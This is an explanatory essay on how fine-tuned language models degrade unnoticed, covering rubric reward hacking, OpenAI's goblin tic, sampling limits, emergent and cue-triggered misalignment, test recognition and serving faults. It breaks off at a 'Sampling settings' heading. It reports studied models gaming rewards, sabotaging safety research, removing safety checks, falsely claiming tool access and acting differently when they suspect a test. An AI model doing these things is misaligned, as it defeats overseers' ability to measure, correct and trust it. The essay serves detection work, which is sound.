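In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, both graded the model's responses to questions from a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a matching run on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points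 from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the average reward on the training task was 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues answer that a judge that is always too strict or too lenient would shift its curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. A judge whose errors change with the responses could do that, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. Many rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized", and a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can meet that criterion on every prompt, whatever the content.

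The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in the science run was 7 points higher than with the full rubric. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each condition had only one run.

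Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the improvement was false. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. The reward curve recorded these rejected criteria as progress. The most common mistake involved criteria with two parts. For example, if a criterion asks for both the usual dose and the maximum dose, a weak judge may credit an answer that gives only one.

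Using a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a great deal. It agreed with the stronger models on about 92% of criteria, and the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the run with this judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, while the run with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain.

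Even so, the medical model trained with the better judge had become worse in other ways. The three strong models preferred it to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

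The judge applied the rubric reasonably well here, and the problem was the rubric itself. About 90% of its weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between this imbalance and the drop in quality as a correlation, and they did not test rubrics with different weights. The imbalance is still the most likely explanation, because a longer answer with more claims will meet more of the criteria that ask for content.

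Quality can also fall almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That test is small, but a comparison on 320 questions, before and after training, leaves little doubt that the model got worse. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

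A developer who chooses between runs by their reward can end up with the worse model. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a modified training method scored lower than the standard method with the training judge, 0.5492 against 0.5640, but did better with an independent judge.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A small flaw in a reward can also last through several generations of a model without lowering any score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how ChatGPT came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in its metaphors.

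People noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins before anyone measured it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of creatures were still rare enough that OpenAI was not especially alarmed. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may predate GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had been noticing it for at least a year.

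In March 2026, users and OpenAI staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the creatures appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, called "Nerdy", had a system prompt that included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

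The prompt explained some of this, but not why the creatures became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore audited the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had intended this. Presumably mentioning a goblin is an easy way to sound playful, and the reward scored familiar jokes as highly as good ones.

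OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, mentions of the creatures also rose in responses without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Those responses mentioned the creatures much less often to begin with, but they made up 97.5% of what users saw.

Training data probably spread the habit further. The reward made creatures more common in the model's responses, and OpenAI reused some of those responses as SFT examples, which made the next model more likely to mention creatures too. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured responses that mentioned creatures. The evidence for how the habit spread is less direct. Rates rose together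 and the words appeared in the data, which OpenAI says only "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice and told the model to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

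OpenAI contrasts the goblin case with bugs that show up as "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric". No evaluation counted goblins, and one goblin in one answer does no harm. The Nerdy reward might have revealed the change, but it scored answers with goblins higher, so a separate plot of it would probably have gone up. The problem was repetition across many conversations, which users and employees noticed because they had so many conversations with the model.

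### What to read besides the average

RL software records more than the average reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the score from each reward function, the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, the average response length and the KL divergence from the starting model. Swift, another training library, also logs the share of responses cut off at the length limit.

Plotting each signal separately is the easiest improvement. In the flattery example, the combined reward rises by 0.05, but separate plots would show approval rising from 0.5 to 0.9 and quality falling from 0.8 to 0.7, which a developer would easily notice. Separate plots also help when the weights change, since the combined rewards of two runs with different weights are not comparable. They don't help when the rising signal is itself flawed, as in the goblin example.

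The spread of rewards shows whether the scorer still distinguishes between responses. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. If the average is high and the spread is close to zero, the model has probably learned all it can from that scorer, and any remaining differences may be mostly noise or quirks of the judge.

Response length is worth plotting separately because it is easy to exploit. Lambert describes it as the most rewarded surface feature and the easiest to over-optimise. The legal model's answers grew longer as they got worse. Tracking the share of truncated responses would have revealed the problem in the late science run, where every response hit the length limit. Length can also grow for good reasons, such as when a model learns to work through a problem in more steps, so a rise is a reason to read the responses but doesn't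 prove a fault.

KL is harder to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a value above 15 as a sign that the model has moved too far and may have lost abilities. That threshold only makes sense if the software sums the differences over a whole response, because a per-token average is far smaller. More importantly, KL can be low even when a model has become worse. The legal model's logged KL was only about 0.007 when its accuracy had already dropped to 33%. A verbal tic also has little effect on KL. If the share of responses that mention a goblin rises from 0.1% to 1% and nothing else changes, KL for the whole response rises by only about 0.014.

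*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls reward and KL together the standard training dashboard and concludes that they give no signal of over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a judgement from outside the training loop. Yang and colleagues used their expensive judge only at every 20th step to limit the cost. Lambert describes a method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that needs no stronger judge. The company split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, ran RL against one of them and scored the responses with both. A growing gap between the scores means that the model is exploiting peculiarities of the reward model used in training, but the method can't reveal errors common to both halves of the data. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends comparing the model with its SFT version on held-out prompts. The guide regards an exploit as confirmed if the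 reward keeps rising while the win rate stays flat or falls.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the model itself. The model writes ten responses to a prompt while given the rubric, and the check compares how probable those responses are for the same model with and without the rubric. The closer the two results, the more fully the model has absorbed what the rubric asks for. In their four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger judges' rubric scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, but the training judge's reward was always highest at or near the last checkpoint. The check should help detect problems caused by a weak judge, but it cannot find faults in the rubric because it treats the rubric as the target.

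If these checks reveal a problem, the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests going back to the last checkpoint where the win rate was improving, then making β two to three times larger or subtracting a length penalty from the reward. Its example penalty is 0.001 for each token beyond 500, which would take 0.5 off the reward for a 1,000-token response. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that could outweigh everything else, so a developer would need to adjust the penalty to the scale of the reward.

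The guide also recommends reading the 20 responses with the highest reward and looking for shared features, such as the same opening compliment or bullet points everywhere. These responses show most clearly what the scorer favours. A random sample is also useful, since a tic can be common without appearing in the top 20. Once a reader suspects a particular word or habit, the developer can repeat OpenAI's audit on a small scale by comparing how each reward signal scores saved responses to the same prompts with and without that feature.

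## Why sampled conversations can look clean

Reading a model's responses can reveal faults that no training metric records. Finding no faults is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample can miss a failure by chance. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of conversations and a developer reads n of them, chosen at random. The probability that none contains a failure is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

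If a model fails in 0.5% of conversations, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no failures. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 5,000 failures daily.

The formula also gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 200 clean conversations, the failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day at a million conversations a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean conversations.

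The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the calculation assumes that the reader spots every failure. If the reader spots only half, the limit doubles, to 3% for 200 conversations. The calculation also assumes that the sample has the same mix of conversations that users will have, which is rarely true before release.

### Rare situations

Some failures can happen only in rare situations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the model responds badly. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no such messages (0.9999^1,000), so a developer usually couldn't use it to check how the model handles them. To show that the model mishandles fewer than one in ten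 of these messages, a developer would need about 30 of them without a failure, which would take a random sample of around 300,000 messages.

Sampling users instead of single messages helps. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show these signs, so a week of conversations from 1,000 random users would include at least one such person about half the time. That is far more text to read, but the reviewer also sees what came before the worrying message.

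Automatic searches can produce far more false alarms than real finds when relevant messages are rare. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A million messages contain about 100 relevant ones, so the detector finds about 99 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

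The company therefore also runs offline evaluations on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automatic grader rated 92% of an updated GPT-5's responses as acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version. The remaining 8% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Unacceptable responses also fell more on this test (89%) than in real traffic (an estimated 65%). Human ratings are imperfect too, since clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

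### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A developer can learn more from the same prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that gets a safe response on the first attempt may get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts, and repeated sampling can reveal this. The developer can also calculate the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities.

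If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one failure is

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 prompts at 0.01% each, the aggregate risk is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a deployment larger than the test set will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of prompts by fitting a line to the ten highest in the test set. Under their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.01% (10⁻⁴) among 100 prompts and 0.1% (10⁻³) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and shrinks by another quarter with each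 further tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.56% (10⁻²·²⁵) among 10,000 prompts and 2.1% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer when a behaviour absent from testing will probably appear after release. But they assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and the developer has to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method can't forecast behaviours nobody anticipates, such as the goblins at OpenAI.

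### Failures concentrated in one group

An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a model fails in 40% of conversations with one group of users, who account for 2.5% of traffic, and never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain about five from this group and about two failures, which a reader could easily attribute to chance. About 13% of such samples would contain no failures.

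If the developer instead took ten conversations from the group itself, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 99.4%. This is a reason to sample separately by language, topic, personality setting and any other division that might matter. But each small sample can reliably detect only common failures, since ten clean conversations are still consistent with a failure rate of about 26% within the group. The developer also has to think of the right division first, which is hard when the failures depend on something as specific as a format that appeared in the training data.

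### Narrow training with broad effects

The easiest conversations to sample during a training run are the model's responses to the training prompts. These mainly show whether the model has learned the task, and may not reveal changes in its behaviour on other prompts. One such change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

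In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They found that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a misaligned answer rate of 20% on such questions and 65% when the questions were reworded to evoke coding. A developer who sampled only coding requests would have missed the broader change. In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the model showed no broad misalignment on the original tests.

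Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers. All but one of these models eventually reached the maximum reward, so their reward curves would have looked excellent.

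The effect also appears in newer experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) points out that rates vary a lot between questions. A short list of test questions may therefore contain only those that rarely produce misaligned answers.

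All of these datasets were deliberately bad throughout, which is unlikely in a normal training run. When Wang and colleagues trained on natural human mistakes instead, such as poor answers to mathematics questions, fewer than 1% of responses were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. Mixing in ordinary data also helps. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat showed significant misalignment. Both results are reassuring about an accidental error in a large dataset, but they rely on standard test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass those and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data.

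### Misalignment that needs a cue

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. The other experiments also asked questions once in their usual form and once with a cue from the training data.

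| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% (the fishing trip question) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer requested as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% (the same request) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as class material) |
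| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% (answer requested as a Python string) |

The result for teaching requests shows that the training data from the earlier control experiment can cause misalignment, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even with the cue.

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 ordinary examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment completely, but they measured this on the standard questions. The last row of the table suggests that this kind of repair can leave a little misalignment, although 0.41% is still a large improvement. Mixing good and bad data from the start left far more. The misalignment left after the repair was concentrated in two of the eight test questions, so the average understates how badly the model does on those two.

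A cue can trigger a trained behaviour even if the connection makes no sense to a person. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a system prompt during training that presents the bad behaviour as requested or acceptable, to stop the model from carrying it over to other situations. They trained GPT-4.1 this way on a dataset that contained 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often had the same effect. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some training runs to 90% in others, so testing one run would have revealed little about the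 next.

These were small experiments with supervised fine-tuning, and a full training process may behave differently. Still, they suggest that if a dataset has an unusual format, topic or system prompt, it makes sense to sample some conversations that share that feature but ask about something else. This works only for datasets that the developer can inspect, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search all possible cues.

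### Clean chats and bad behaviour in agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related gap in November 2025 when they trained models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, in what Dubiński and colleagues describe as a production RL setting. The models learned to cheat and also became misaligned more broadly, for example sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the misalignment disappeared on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps using software tools.

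Wang and colleagues saw a similar split in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which consists of 44 chat prompts. However, it was more likely than a version that had not learned to cheat to claim it had answers that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Part of the clean result came from their strict definition of misalignment, which required malice or the promotion of something illegal or unethical and so did not count deceiving a user about a tool.

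Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated the result with an open model in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the reliable way to pass. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. The tests for misalignment included a simulated trading firm in which the model could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to increase its own influence.

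Inoculation prompting prevented the broader misalignment in this experiment. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, although another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection by training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This appeared to work in conversation, where the model approved of reward hacking when asked, defended the view in debates and rated its own cheating favourably. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behaviour in an interview are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

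If a model will use tools, some of the sampled conversations have to be whole tasks with tools, and the reader has to check what the model did as well as its final message.

### Lost knowledge and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at something it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. The fall in Olmo 3 Instruct's factual recall during RL may be an example, though a model can also score lower because it attempts fewer answers. Conversations sampled from the new task will not reveal the loss because they don't test the old ability.

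Training data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which a few otherwise harmless examples of an assistant that always accepts instructions had this effect. Ordinary instruction data could do it as well. In 2024, another team got a similar result with a small number of examples picked from a large harmless dataset.

A more recent case comes from their own experiments with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. About 7% of its responses to the misalignment test were already misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas such as advice to people in distress. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised this rate as much as threefold, mainly in the same areas. Wang and colleagues did not test whether other models behave this way. The finding still suggests developers should look most closely at whatever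 the starting model already did badly, because harmless training data may make it worse.

A developer can detect both kinds of loss fairly easily by running a fixed set of old tests, including requests the model should refuse, on the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

### Long conversations

Most tests and many informal checks use a single question and answer, but users often begin with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured the effect of spreading details over several turns by splitting ordinary test questions into pieces. One question asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one at a time.

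Another language model played the user. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, all 15 models did worse when the information arrived in pieces. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, while its introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a smaller but still large relative loss. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and Hayashi also gave models all the pieces in a single message.

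The models' best attempts were only a little worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. They tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when new facts contradicted it. Because the early mistake stays in the text, later answers build on it.

The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are out of date. The simulated conversations were also tidier than real ones, since the user always eventually supplied every necessary fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops, but in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* they attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Their remedy reduced the drop significantly. On either explanation, a tester who puts the whole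 request into one careful message will get better results than many users do.

Conversation length also affects safety. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

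Even without degradation, a long conversation gives a model more opportunities to fail. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, about 9.5% of conversations with 100 replies will contain at least one harmful reply. Degradation raises that percentage, and single-message tests cannot measure the increase.

Two months after that statement, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In 2026 the company added evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also tried giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context, for cases where the risk becomes clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. These are the company's own measurements, but they show that developers can test long conversations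 before release if they are willing to build the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Test conversations often contain clues, such as invented data or tool outputs that contradict each other. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at noticing such clues. A model can recognise even a simulation based on real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools behave inconsistently.

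In a study OpenAI published in November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they tested respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from anonymised Codex logs. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84% of cases in the test, compared with 5 to 24% in real use.

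How a model interpreted the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified respect for warnings as the subject, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that a developer cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that a model's true behaviour is always somewhat worse than its behaviour in tests.

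Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also describe the problem as growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests to a significant degree but did not always show this in its text, so searching transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" will miss some cases. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

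For the more recent Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. It judged that in over two fifths of its audit transcripts, the model's recognition that it was being tested had shaped a choice, up from about a third for several earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the card's other results.

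Developers can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without a line saying that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts normally and in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison also can't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, because it may have suspected one even without the added line. To find that out, a developer needs records of real use, like the Codex logs in Hsu and Arnesen's study, and those exist only once people are using the model.

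## How the served model can differ from the model that was tested

Users can get worse responses than testers did even when the weights are identical. A server turns the conversation into a sequence of tokens, adds a system prompt, keeps or drops parts of the history, sends the request to a machine, runs the weights at some numerical precision and picks each token under its own sampling settings. Any of these steps can go wrong. Developers who test a checkpoint with separate evaluation software may not run the faulty step, in which case the fault doesn't affect their scores.

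### Prompt format

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text in which special tokens mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The chat template is the program that produces this text. Fine-tuning teaches the model one format, and if the server uses a slightly different one, the model receives prompts unlike those it was trained on.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how much damage this can do. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and replayed about 4,000 test requests. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls (structured requests to run a piece of software such as a search), all of them valid. On vLLM it made only 218 valid ones.

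Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template had an option to add this marker, but vLLM silently dropped it because, for security reasons, it passed on only options that the template function declared by name. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template inserted the list's programming code into the prompt. The model also sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", as the official format required, usually because older messages contained similar labels, and vLLM discarded the call.

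After repairs to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the current request didn't include. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a filter that restricts which tokens the model can produce, and it corrects old labels before the model sees them. Some of the official performance therefore came from software that doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

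A template fault typically makes the model continue the user's message, run on past the end of its answer or print stray markup. The engineer found the main fault by building the prompt outside the server and sending it to an endpoint that accepts raw text. Most of the failures then disappeared, so the fault had to be in how the server applied the template.

### Adapters

Many developers leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In the common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the served weights should be

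W + (α/r) × B × A

where W is an original weight matrix, B and A are the two small trained matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling factor. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, used a rank of 32 and an α of 64 in one of their runs, so the multiplier was 2. A server that assumed a multiplier of 1 would apply only half of what the adapter had learned.

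If the server fails to load the adapter, users get the original model, without the behaviour that fine-tuning added. A casual tester can miss the fault because the original model may still be fluent and polite. A similar problem arises when the server attaches the adapter to a different version of the original model.

Some developers merge the adapter into the original weights to make serving faster, but rounding during the merge can erase small changes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so if the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1. In FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps, the sum becomes about 1.0029.

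To test for these faults, a developer can take a few responses typical of the fine-tuned model and compute their log-probabilities with the adapter off, on and merged. If the "on" values are the same as the "off" values, the server hasn't loaded the adapter. If the merged values are noticeably closer to the "off" values than the "on" values are, the merge has lost part of the training.

### Reduced precision

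Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Developers usually justify it by showing that benchmark accuracy has barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantised models with their 16-bit originals question by question. Across six quantisation schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the scheme that used 8 bits for the weights and 16 for the rest of the calculation caused a negligible number of flips.

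Quantisation can gain as many correct answers as it loses, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. The probabilities of the top two options are then closer together, so a little noise is more likely to swap them. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation changes 5% of the correct answers (30) and 15% of the wrong ones (60). If half of those 60 become correct, accuracy is still 60%, although 60 questions have switched between right and wrong.

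Flips may not matter to someone whose work closely resembles the benchmark, but they matter more in open conversation. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips did significantly worse than the original models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, both when GPT-4 scored the responses and when people examined them.

Those were models from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern also appears in a much larger collection of results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records, covering models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the compressed model got a different set of questions right than the original did.

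Singh also calculates how many questions a developer needs to show that two models are equally accurate within a chosen margin:

n = (2.486 × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and m is the margin. That many questions gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero, and any real difference raises the number needed. Two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.58 points apart on a mathematics test, but on 17.7% of questions only one of them was right. Showing that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 2,730 questions, and the test had 1,000. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none had a margin stated in advance. The claims may still be true, but "no measurable loss" often means only that the test was too small to detect a loss.

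Precision loss is rarely obvious in short answers and is more likely to appear in long ones, where an early error affects everything after it. The best test is to run the tested and served versions on the same questions, including some that need long answers, and count how many answers change between right and wrong.

### Sampling settings

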